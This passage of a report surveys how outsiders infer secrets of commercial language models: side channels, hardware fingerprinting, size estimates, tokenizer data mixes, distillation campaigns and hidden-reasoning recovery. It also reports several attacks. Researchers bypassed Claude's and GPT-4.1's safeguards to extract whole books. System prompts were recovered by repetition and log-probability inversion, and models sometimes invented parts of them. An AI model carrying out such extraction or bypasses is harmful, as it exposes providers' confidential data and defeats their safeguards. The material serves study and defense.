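Speculative decoding makes the problem harder to fix, because the number of tokens in a piece depends on how many drafted tokens the large model accepted. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tried to identify from the traffic which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. With the model's randomness set low, they were right 78 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the drafting method, compared with 2 percent for random guessing. Their accuracy fell to 20 to 40 percent when they trained on other questions about similar subjects. Making every piece the same size removed nearly all of the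 leak but made each piece 230 times larger.

One drafting method can also expose the provider's data. It looks up likely continuations in a store of text. Wei and colleagues showed that a customer who watches which drafts succeed can recover the contents of that store at more than 25 tokens a second, so any confidential documents in it would leak.

Traffic analysis generally exposes users. An eavesdropper may learn that someone asked about an illness or a crime, but nothing that would help build a similar model. Shared prompt stores also expose users, but to other customers. Customers who time their own requests expose the model and the systems around it, as with the design of the embedding model and OpenAI's move to faster methods for GPT-4. Leaks about users have harmed confidentiality more than leaks about the model, and providers can close most of the leaks about users without withholding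 anything from the public.

### Working out the hardware

Even the text of an answer can contain clues about the machine that produced it. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 100.4 + 0.4 + 0.5, rounded to a whole number after each addition. Adding from the left gives 100.8, which rounds to 101, and then 101.5, which rounds to 102. Adding the last two numbers first gives 0.9, which rounds to 1, and then 101.4, which rounds to 101.

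Real chips round far more finely, but different chips and programs add in different orders, and a language model does billions of additions. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, the tiny differences in rounding can change which one the model picks. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked the same model the same yes-or-no question about football on three set-ups. The probability of "yes" was 38, 50 and 56 percent.

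Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on log-probabilities from machines whose set-ups they knew. It had to distinguish 18 set-ups, combining three Nvidia chips, two number formats and three versions of one software component. After 256 requests, it was right 84 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. But the researchers needed their own copy of the model. When they trained the classifier on some models and tested it on others, it identified the number format correctly between 23 and 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

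Wimbauer and colleagues used only the text of a model's answers, without log-probabilities, to identify the chip and software it was running on. They tested three small open models on 30 such combinations. With the models' randomness switched off, they identified every component correctly, and for one model 113 prompts were enough. With randomness on, they still identified the main serving program about three times in four, but often got the chip wrong.

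A customer could use this to check that a provider runs the expensive chips it advertises. An attacker could use it to identify the program a provider runs and then look for known security holes in it. The method requires a working replica of every set-up it might have to recognise, which Wimbauer and colleagues call infeasible for the closed systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It mostly exposes companies that host open models, whose weights are already public.

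### Estimating size from speed and price

To produce a token, a model's chips have to read from memory all the weights used for that token. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each, and its chips can together read 10 trillion bytes a second. Reading 200 billion bytes takes a fiftieth of a second, so the model can write at most 50 tokens a second for one user. An analyst who knows the speed and the chips can work backwards to estimate the model's size. Price is a second clue because a larger model needs more chip time for each token.

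*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) used price and speed to argue that the leading models had shrunk. Erdil was then at Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. The baseline was GPT-4, which Erdil estimated had 1.8 trillion weights and which cost $60 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and generated at most about 55 tokens a second. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o cost $10 and generated 100 to 150 tokens a second.

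Erdil then used Epoch's model of running costs to estimate how fast and cheaply OpenAI could serve GPT-4, and hypothetical smaller versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. A version about one eighth the size of GPT-4 fitted GPT-4o's speed and price. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion. Erdil settled on around 200 billion but said this "could easily be off by a factor of 2", which gives a range of roughly 100 to 400 billion.

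The estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was looser. The model wrote about 60 tokens a second at $15 per million tokens, and Erdil thought a very efficient operator might just break even at that price with a model as large as GPT-4. Erdil estimated about 400 billion parameters by assuming that Anthropic charged well above its costs and noting that the model hardly slowed down on very long texts.

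Both estimates depend on information that outsiders can't see. They start from an unofficial figure for GPT-4's size, because OpenAI's report on the model didn't give one. The profit margin is also a guess. If a provider's costs are $5 and it charges $10, an analyst who assumes it sells at cost will think the model is twice as expensive to run as it is. If a company sells at a loss to win customers, its model will look smaller than it is.

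Speed is just as ambiguous. If the imaginary model above suddenly wrote 100 tokens a second instead of 50, a customer timing it couldn't tell why. The developer may have replaced it with a model half the size, or compressed the weights from two bytes each to one, which halves the data to be read without removing any weights. Speculative decoding could also have doubled the speed, as Carlini and Nasr found OpenAI's shortcuts did for easy requests.

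Mixture-of-experts models cause the largest errors. A model with a trillion weights that uses only 50 billion of them for each token could also reach 100 tokens a second in this example. This would be harder in practice, because a provider processes many requests together and they use different parts of the model. Erdil's calculation scaled GPT-4 down as a whole, so it assumes that GPT-4o uses the same share of its weights for each token. If GPT-4o uses a smaller share, its real total would be higher than the estimate.

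### Estimating size from what a model knows

Analysts can avoid the problems with using speed and price by looking at what a model can do. For *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, Epoch AI searched for models whose training compute might exceed 10^25 operations, a threshold that also appears in European law. When developers gave too little information for a direct estimate, Epoch AI estimated language models' training compute from their benchmark scores.

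Benchmark scores are a poor guide to size, because developers keep getting better results from models of the same size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month among open models of the same size. An analyst who used last year's scores to estimate a new model's size would greatly overestimate it.

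Li's alternative is to count the obscure facts a model can reproduce. Unlike the answer to a reasoning problem, the year a minor museum opened can't be worked out, so the model must have stored it in its weights. Earlier experiments suggest that each weight holds about 2 to 4 bits of factual information, so a model that can reproduce more obscure facts should have more weights, whatever its design.

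The test has about 1,300 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Li gave it to 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, and fitted a line:

*A* = α log₁₀ *N* + β,

where *A* is the share of questions answered correctly, *N* is the number of weights and α is 0.159. A model ten times larger thus scores about 16 percentage points higher. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li reads the line in the other direction. The release date made almost no difference, so older and newer models of the same size knew about as much.

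To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. Half of the estimates were within a factor of 1.5 of the true size, and 72 percent were within a factor of 2. Some were far off, such as about 490 billion weights for Nvidia's Nemotron, which has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Nine times in ten, the true size should fall between about a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. The method puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion weights, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

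Even that range may be too narrow for the largest models. Only two of the open models that Li used for comparison have more than a trillion weights, so estimates above that size rely on very little evidence.

The method also underestimates the size of models that decline questions they could have answered correctly. With this line, losing about five percentage points that way halves the estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus seems to show this. Without extended reasoning, its estimated size falls from about 1.3 trillion weights in version 4.6 to 538 billion in 4.7 and 236 billion in 4.8. Li does not believe the model shrank, and treats the later figures as lower limits because those versions refuse far more often.

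The estimates also depend on how the test is scored. An earlier version, which deducted points for wrong answers, put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion weights and Claude Opus 4.6 at 5.3 trillion, according to a summary on longform.social. Without the deduction, the estimates are 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 and 1.6 trillion for Opus with extended reasoning. The earlier Opus estimate is above the new range's upper limit of 5.1 trillion. Any single number from this method is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

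Counting the facts a model knows has an advantage for estimating the total size of mixture-of-experts models. Li found that these models' scores followed the total number of weights more closely than the number used for each token, presumably because the facts are spread over all of a model's parts. Speed depends more on the weights used for each token. Two analysts could therefore publish very different sizes for the same model because one counted facts and the other measured speed.

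### Few estimates ever meet the facts

GPT-4 and GPT-4o allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent on Li's test and GPT-4o scored 65.4 percent, which on Li's line makes GPT-4 about 1.6 times as large. Erdil's estimate makes it eight times as large. Both methods have large enough errors that neither result rules out the other, and OpenAI may have taught GPT-4o more facts per weight by training it for longer. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to treat the figure of 200 billion as established.

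Only OpenAI and Anthropic could confirm the sizes of the models that Erdil assessed, and neither has published them. An analyst at Epoch AI estimated that an average GPT-4o query uses less energy than a lightbulb does in five minutes. The closest thing to a confirmation came when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later corroborated that estimate, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. This suggests that outsiders can estimate a model's energy use roughly correctly. It doesn't confirm any particular size, since a small model and a large one that uses few of its weights at a time can need similar amounts of energy.

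Li's data can be used to check a model's ancestry as well as its size. Models that share weights tend to give the same wrong answers to obscure questions, which unrelated models almost never do. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine questions that both got wrong. This is a small sample, but the result is consistent with Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update of 4 through further training.

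## What a model's text reveals about its training and instructions

Researchers and users have used models' output to recover passages of training data, hidden instructions and, in one case, a document that Anthropic had used to shape its model's character. Published tokenizers, the tables used to split text into tokens, give further clues about training data. Recovered text is hard to authenticate because a language model can write a convincing imitation of almost any document.

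### Tokenizers and the mix of training data

A developer builds a tokenizer by running an automatic procedure on a large sample of text. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers so that customers can estimate the cost of a request, and the tokenizer for Anthropic's first two generations of Claude is also public. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that roughly what the sample contained can be inferred from the tokenizer.

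Most language models use a procedure called byte-pair encoding to build their tokens. It starts with single bytes, which in English text are single characters, and counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs. It joins the most frequent pair into a new token and counts again. If "t" and "h" are the most common pair, they become "th", and a later step may join "th" and "e". The tokenizer stores the merges in the order they were made. The 52nd merge in GPT-4o's list joins a semicolon to a line break, a pair that is rare in prose but common in computer code.

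The order limits what the mix can have been. Suppose a million characters of English contain 30,000 cases of "th" and no semicolon followed by a line break, while a million characters of code contain 5,000 and 20,000. If the semicolon pair came first in the list, the share of code, α, must satisfy

20α ≥ 5α + 30(1 − α),

so code made up at least two thirds of the sample. If "th" came first, code made up at most two thirds. Each later merge adds another limit. In general, for the pair *m* that the procedure chose at a given step and every rival pair *p*,

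Σ α_i c_i(*m*) ≥ Σ α_i c_i(*p*),

where α_i is the share of category *i* and c_i counts how often a pair occurs in text of that category at that step. The researchers have to count pairs in their own samples, not the developer's, so the limits conflict slightly. They look for the shares that break them least.

The researchers tested this on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 for random guessing. With five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, it was about 1.3 points, because the vocabularies overlap. Accuracy also depends on having samples similar to the training text. For tokenizers trained on web text in ten languages, the error rose from about 0.015 points to 1.7 when the researchers counted pairs in Wikipedia instead.

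Errors of that size would hardly affect the main findings about commercial tokenizers. GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on a sample that was 99 percent English. The sample for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, which GPT-4 also used, was 63 percent code, and the sample for GPT-4o's was 39 percent text in languages other than English. The early Claude tokenizer's sample was about 58 percent code and 17 percent books.

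But a tokenizer can be a poor guide to a model's training data, because a developer need not train the two on the same mix. Meta reported that books made up 4.5 percent of LLaMA's training data, while Hayase and colleagues estimated that they made up 23 percent of its tokenizer's. For Llama 3, Meta reused all 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer and added 27,744 of its own. Nearly half of the text used to learn the added merges was not in English, but Meta reported that such text made up a little over 5 percent of the model's training data.

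A tokenizer can also contain traces of a particular source. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "davidjl", a token in OpenAI's tokenizers that comes from a Reddit user's data. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why such rare strings are the best evidence. A common word becomes a token with or without a given dataset, so its presence doesn't show whether the developer used that dataset. But suppose a rare string must occur 1,000 times to become a token, and it occurs 100 times in one dataset and 950 times elsewhere. It then becomes a token only if the developer included that dataset.

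On a benchmark, the researchers' method was better overall than the best earlier one at identifying which datasets had been used to train a tokenizer. It did not always perform best when false accusations had to stay below 1 percent, the setting that matters to anyone accusing a company of using their data. The defences they tested, including removing rare tokens, still left a detectable trace at the vocabulary sizes of commercial models.

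A good data mix is useful to a competitor because finding one takes many expensive experiments. But the rough proportions of data in a tokenizer's sample are weak evidence of that mix. Meta benefited more directly from the published tokenizer, which saved it from building the first 100,000 merges, though a tokenizer accounts for little of a model's cost.

### Memorised books

Models store some of their training text closely enough to reproduce it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A text is memorised if it is stored in some form in the weights, and extracted if the model writes it out. A model may have memorised text that nobody has extracted.

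In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT. Their longest verbatim passage ran to slightly over 4,000 characters, perhaps 700 words. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered far longer passages from four commercial models in August and September 2025. Apart from a short piece of each book's opening, they gave the models none of its text. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

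| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok complied without a bypass. The team recovered more than 94 percent of four books from Claude, including *1984*. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4 percent covers only the text it produced before refusing. The table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorised, because the settings differed.

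Most of the other attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less. The team had mostly chosen books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily, and mainly reported the best run for each. The study shows that commercial models can contain whole books nearly word for word, but it doesn't estimate how many books they contain.

The main evidence that the models were remembering text rather than inventing it is the length of the matches. Each extra word multiplies the ways a sentence could have gone, so a long match is very unlikely to be chance. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words. Ahmed and colleagues counted only passages with at least 100 matching words, allowing small gaps, and divided the total by the length of the book. They also tried the method on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended.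 It failed at the first step, as expected for a book the models had not been trained on.

GPT-4.1's attempt at *A Game of Thrones* shows why the rule has to be strict. The model wrote pages with the right characters, a similar plot and much the same mood, and a reader without the book at hand could easily have taken them for the original. But no passage passed the test, so the score was zero.

A looser rule for counting matches can produce much larger numbers. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* studied three models that its authors had trained further on books, and reported recovering up to 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books. Cooper argues that this figure is invalid. It counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt, and the requests included detailed summaries of the passages sought. A capable model could produce many such matches from the summary alone.

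Testing the models on books they cannot have seen would show how high the score goes without any memorisation, but the study did not do this. It did train GPT-4o on synthetic stories instead of real books, and the model still scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, which the paper describes as near-zero extraction. Cooper replies that 19.4 percent can't mean almost nothing in a control and a fifth of a book in the main results.

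Cooper co-wrote the rival study and so has some stake in its stricter standard, but the objection about the missing control is valid regardless. It doesn't apply to the longest single passages in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reach about 460 words and which Cooper accepts as genuine extraction.

Books recovered from a model are of little use for building another, since anyone who wants the text of Harry Potter can get a cleaner copy for less than $120. Recovered text matters more as evidence in copyright cases. Ahmed and colleagues note that in the two American cases decided when they wrote, the judges found no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' books. A German court, in a ruling under appeal, held that memorised text can infringe copyright both when it is stored in a model and when the model outputs it.

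The team warned the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended.

### Hidden prompts

The system prompt contains the instructions that a provider or business customer places before the user's text. Outsiders have tried to recover these instructions by getting the model to repeat them and by working backwards from its log-probabilities.

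Morris and Zhao (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, showed that the second way was possible. From the probabilities for a single next token, they recovered 27 percent of hidden prompts exactly on Llama 2 7B, an open model. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on this with the same property that gives away a model's width. For any two tokens *i* and *k*,

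log *p_i* − log *p_k* = (*W_i* − *W_k*) · *h*,

where *W_i* and *W_k* are their rows in the final table of weights. A few thousand such differences therefore carry all the information in *h*, the model's internal summary of everything it has read so far, including the hidden prompt. For GPT-3.5-turbo, about 4,600 log-probabilities would do the work of 100,277. That made it practical to use many tokens of an answer instead of one, and details of a prompt often show up only later in the answer. The team trained a second model to turn this information into a guess at the prompt.

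With Llama 2 Chat, the method recovered 51 percent of ordinary prompts exactly, compared with 23 percent for the best earlier method. For requests to write code, the rates were 60 percent and 17 percent. With the newer Llama 3 Instruct, the method recovered 33 percent of ordinary prompts.

System prompts were much harder to recover than ordinary prompts. Nazir and colleagues scored each guess by its overlap with the true prompt, with 100 meaning that both contain the same tokens. Guesses at ordinary prompts to Llama 2 Chat scored 89, but guesses at system prompts from two collections scored only 38 and 34. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44. A guess at that level may get the subject right but much of the wording wrong, and a reader can't tell from the guess alone which parts are correct.

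This method no longer works on most leading commercial models, because it needs log-probabilities for thousands of chosen tokens and those models no longer return any. It also performed poorly when trained on one model and applied to another.

A model may invent parts of the system prompt it reproduces. Richard Weiss, who extracted the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the day of its release, reported that Claude models since version 4 had tended to invent sections at the start of the prompt. If several attempts produce the same wording, the text is more likely to be real, but the best check is to compare it with a copy from the provider.

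Anthropic publishes system prompts for Claude, and xAI began publishing those for its Grok models in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to one of them. Outsiders can use the published prompts to recognise an invented one. But if a recovered prompt repeatedly differs from the published version, that would be a reason to ask the provider which prompt it is using.

A system prompt tells a finished model how to behave, so a competitor who copies it can reproduce some of the product's manner but not the model's underlying ability. The loss may be greater for a small business whose product is mostly a clever prompt on somebody else's model. Nazir and colleagues advise against relying on a model's training, or on the cost of an attack, to keep sensitive prompts secret.

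### Claude's character document

While extracting that system prompt, Weiss noticed a section headed "soul_overview" that looked too specific to be one of the usual hallucinations. Weiss then recovered a document of about 14,000 tokens describing the character and values that Anthropic wanted Claude to have. The programmer Willison (2025) recounts in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that the model appeared to have memorised this document in training, and that it wasn't part of the system prompt.

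Weiss had no original to compare the text with. The main evidence was that ten repeats of one response matched except for a dropped parenthesis. This is weak evidence if randomness was switched off, because a model then gives nearly the same answer every time, true or invented. Matching repeats are stronger evidence with randomness on, because a 99 percent chance of repeating each token would reproduce a 1,000-token passage only about once in 23,000 tries. Even then, they would show only that the model had a fixed text in its weights, not who wrote it or whether Anthropic meant the model to follow it.

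Willison waited to write about the text until Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that it was based on a real document. She said the company had trained Claude on that document, including by supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples. The extracted versions were not always completely accurate, she added, but most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". Anthropic was still revising the document and intended to publish the full version.

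Anthropic published the document in January 2026 as a constitution. The published text has over 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*), about two and a half times as many as the recovered text. Anthropic had continued to work on the document, so a passage missing from Weiss's version may be a later addition rather than a gap in the model's memory. Askell's word is therefore still the main evidence that the recovered text is accurate.

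Anthropic's announcement revealed more about its training than the leak had. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages, and Claude uses it to write practice conversations, example answers and rankings of possible answers, all of which can be used to train later versions. Another developer could borrow this approach, and may use the wording freely because Anthropic gave up its copyright, but would first need a capable model. Since the document describes how such a model should behave, copying it would most likely make a model better behaved rather than more dangerous.

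Anthropic argues that publishing *Claude's Constitution* lets people outside the company tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. If Claude declines a request, for instance, a reader can check whether Anthropic wanted that or whether the training went wrong. This works less well for some of Anthropic's specialised models, because the constitution covers the general-access models and the company acknowledges that some of the others don't fully fit it.

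## Hidden reasoning and the copying of abilities

A company can try to match a rival's model through distillation, which means training its own model on text the rival's model wrote. This works better when the text includes the reasoning behind each answer, and fear of distillation has become a main reason companies hide their models' reasoning. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US government agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a very large scale.

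### How one model learns from another

The model that supplies the text is called the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. The student's developer collects many questions, such as programming tasks, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then trains the student on these questions and answers as it would on any other text, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

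Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, write the quantity that this training reduces as

*L* = −log *p_S*(*y* | *x*),

averaged over all the examples. Here *x* is the question, *y* is the text that the student should learn to write, and *p_S* is the probability that the student gives to that text. Suppose the teacher's answer has three tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Adding up the three negative logarithms gives about 3.2, most of it from the third token. If training raises that token's probability to 0.5, the total falls to about 1.6.

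The formula uses only the teacher's text, so the student can have a different number of layers and a different width. Its vocabulary can also differ, because it splits the text with its own tokenizer. This is why DeepSeek could distill R1 into small Qwen and Llama models. Keeping an architecture secret therefore doesn't protect a model against distillation.

A student model can learn more from each token if it also sees the probabilities that the teacher model gave to alternative tokens. Providers have mostly stopped returning these probabilities, but a student can still be trained on the text alone. The student's quality depends partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much compute the developer has for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers.

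A teacher model can also help train a student without writing anything for it to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the good ones, so the developer needs a way to score the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude as the grader. The student then learns from its own attempts. Hiding the teacher's reasoning does little to prevent this, because a grade is useful without an explanation.

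Leading developers routinely distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. They object, however, to "adversarial" distillation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another.

### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

A student trained only on the answer to "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?" learns that 47 follows this question. The reasoning also shows how to calculate the answer. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, but 6 numbers are multiples of both, so 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. A student that has learned to write out these steps can apply them to other numbers. Each step is also fairly easy to predict from the one before. Without the steps, the student has to do the whole calculation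 before it writes anything.

Anthropic trained one student model on Claude Opus 4.8's output with its full reasoning, and another on output with only summaries of that reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, the first solved 80.4 percent and the second 71.8 percent, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

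The student trained on full reasoning solved 402 problems, and the student trained on summaries solved 359. The student with summaries failed 44 percent more often but still solved nearly nine tenths as many problems. How much either student learned from Claude depends on its score before training, which the paper doesn't give. If the student with summaries had started at 70 percent, it would have learned almost nothing from them. If it had started at 40 percent, it would have gained most of the benefit of the full reasoning.

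OpenAI found the same ranking in its own comparison. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that student models trained on exact reasoning outperformed those trained on summaries in coding and defensive security. Both companies benefit from the conclusion that reasoning needs protection, but academic work also finds that step-by-step reasoning teaches a student model much more than answers alone.

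A student model can benefit from reconstructed reasoning even if nobody has seen the teacher's real reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning they had reconstructed for GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model that shows customers only answers and summaries. The student scored 52.4 percent on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 16.4 percent when trained on the answers and summaries. In some tests with an open model, whose true reasoning was available for comparison, students trained on the reconstructed reasoning did better than those trained on the original, which contained dead ends.

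The 36-point gap probably overstates how much ability the student gained from GPT-5.4 mini, because training on bare answers can make a model worse. Another student in the study, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 71.2 to 61.0 percent on the same test after such training, so part of the gap may be damage that training on the reconstructed reasoning avoided. Both students were also small, with 7 or 8 billion weights, and a large model that already reasons well might gain less. Still, a provider can't assume that showing only summaries prevents others from copying its model's reasoning ability.

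In August 2026, researchers showed that outsiders could recover the hidden reasoning itself from the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Willison (2026) in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*.

### From a trade secret to a safety measure

When OpenAI first hid a model's reasoning in 2024, it cited competition as one reason. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning from OpenAI's models. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, recalls that Google's Gemini at first showed users its reasoning but quickly stopped, probably because Google feared distillation.

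Privacy is another reason to hide a model's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech point out that the reasoning may repeat the model's hidden instructions, the provider's safety rules or private information from the conversation.

By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI were presenting the protection of reasoning as a safety measure. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that companies have used distillation to build models close to the best available, then released them without comparable safeguards, which could let people use them to do serious harm in biology or cybersecurity. As an example, Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) of distilling the cyber abilities of leading American models. OpenAI's argument also centres on skills that are useful to both attackers and defenders, such as offensive security.

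Distillation loses safeguards because it copies only what the copier asks for. Some safeguards are filters that run beside the teacher model and block dangerous requests, and the student model never learns these. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the teacher, but a student trained on a million answers about programming gets few examples of refusals about biological weapons.

But a company can add safeguards or leave them out whether it distils a model or trains one from scratch. Distillation mainly lets a careless developer get a dangerous ability sooner and for less money. Developers still have a better reason to hide reasoning than to hide most of their architecture, because detailed reasoning about breaking into computers could teach that skill to a model whose weights anyone can then download.

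### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told American lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported. Eleven days later, Anthropic said publicly that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

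| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe versions of sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision; later, Claude's reasoning |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by agents |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, for less than 1 percent. These shares don't show how much each company benefited, because some of DeepSeek's requests were for step-by-step reasoning, which is worth more per exchange than an ordinary answer.

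Anthropic said it had identified all three companies with high confidence. It used data attached to the requests to trace them to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and it matched similar data to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It discovered MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running and compared the timing with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had noticed the same actors on their own systems.

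Request data traced to named employees are good evidence, if Anthropic describes them accurately. The switch to the new model is weaker evidence, because ordinary customers also try new models. Anthropic published its conclusions but not the underlying records, so nobody outside the company can check who sent which requests.

It is also easier to show who controlled an account than what they wanted from it. American agencies later reported that MiniMax had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so this broke its rules, but a company that uses Claude to write software isn't necessarily training a model on the results. Some of the 13 million exchanges may have been for software development. Anthropic says the requests did not look like normal use, because they came in enormous numbers, followed repetitive patterns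 and concentrated on the few skills most useful for training.

OpenAI's account of 30 September 2026 concerns a smaller campaign aimed at hidden reasoning. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI noticed the first signs on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, the two busiest days, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern, an average of four per user. By comparison, the accounts in Anthropic's report averaged more than 600 exchanges each over their whole campaigns. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully stopped the campaign. OpenAI says the operators did not break its encryption or get into its customers' stored conversations.

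OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and says it isn't clear whether the rest was connected. It cited no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. That is plausible, since explaining how it recognised one campaign would help the next one avoid detection, but it leaves readers with only a competitor's word. Anthropic at least described the kinds of evidence it had used.

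### The American agencies' list

By then, the American government was making the same accusation. In April 2026, the White House's science office found that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). The most detailed official document, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, followed in September. In it, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI.

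Part of the agencies' case against DeepSeek can't be right as written. They name twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve came out after that, so DeepSeek could not have used those eight to train either model. Claude 3.7, for example, appeared in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September.

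The agencies place the copying between late 2024 and mid-2025, before OpenAI had released GPT-5 or Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5. They may have been thinking of later versions of DeepSeek's two models, which the company continued to update under the same names, but that doesn't fit these dates either.

Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. Anyone can run that model on their own machines and train another on its output, so its presence on the list is not evidence of extraction from a closed API.

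These mistakes don't clear DeepSeek. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time to help train the original R1, Anthropic had already reported finding DeepSeek's researchers among its users, and the agencies may have better evidence that they can't publish. But most of the models on the list can't have contributed to the R1 that surprised the industry in January 2025. Because the document gets easily checked dates wrong, it also deserves less trust on claims that outsiders can't check.

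The agencies' largest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. Billions of tokens are few compared with the trillions on which developers train leading models. They could still matter a great deal, because developers use this sort of material late in training, when a modest number of good examples can change a model's abilities considerably. Only the accused companies could test this, by comparing a model trained with the distilled data against the same model trained without it.

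### The replies, and how much distillation explains

In July 2026, the Trump administration made an earlier version of the charge, accusing Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model, Kimi K3. China rejected the accusation and replied that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Outside researchers also objected that there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to technical innovations in Kimi K3, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026).

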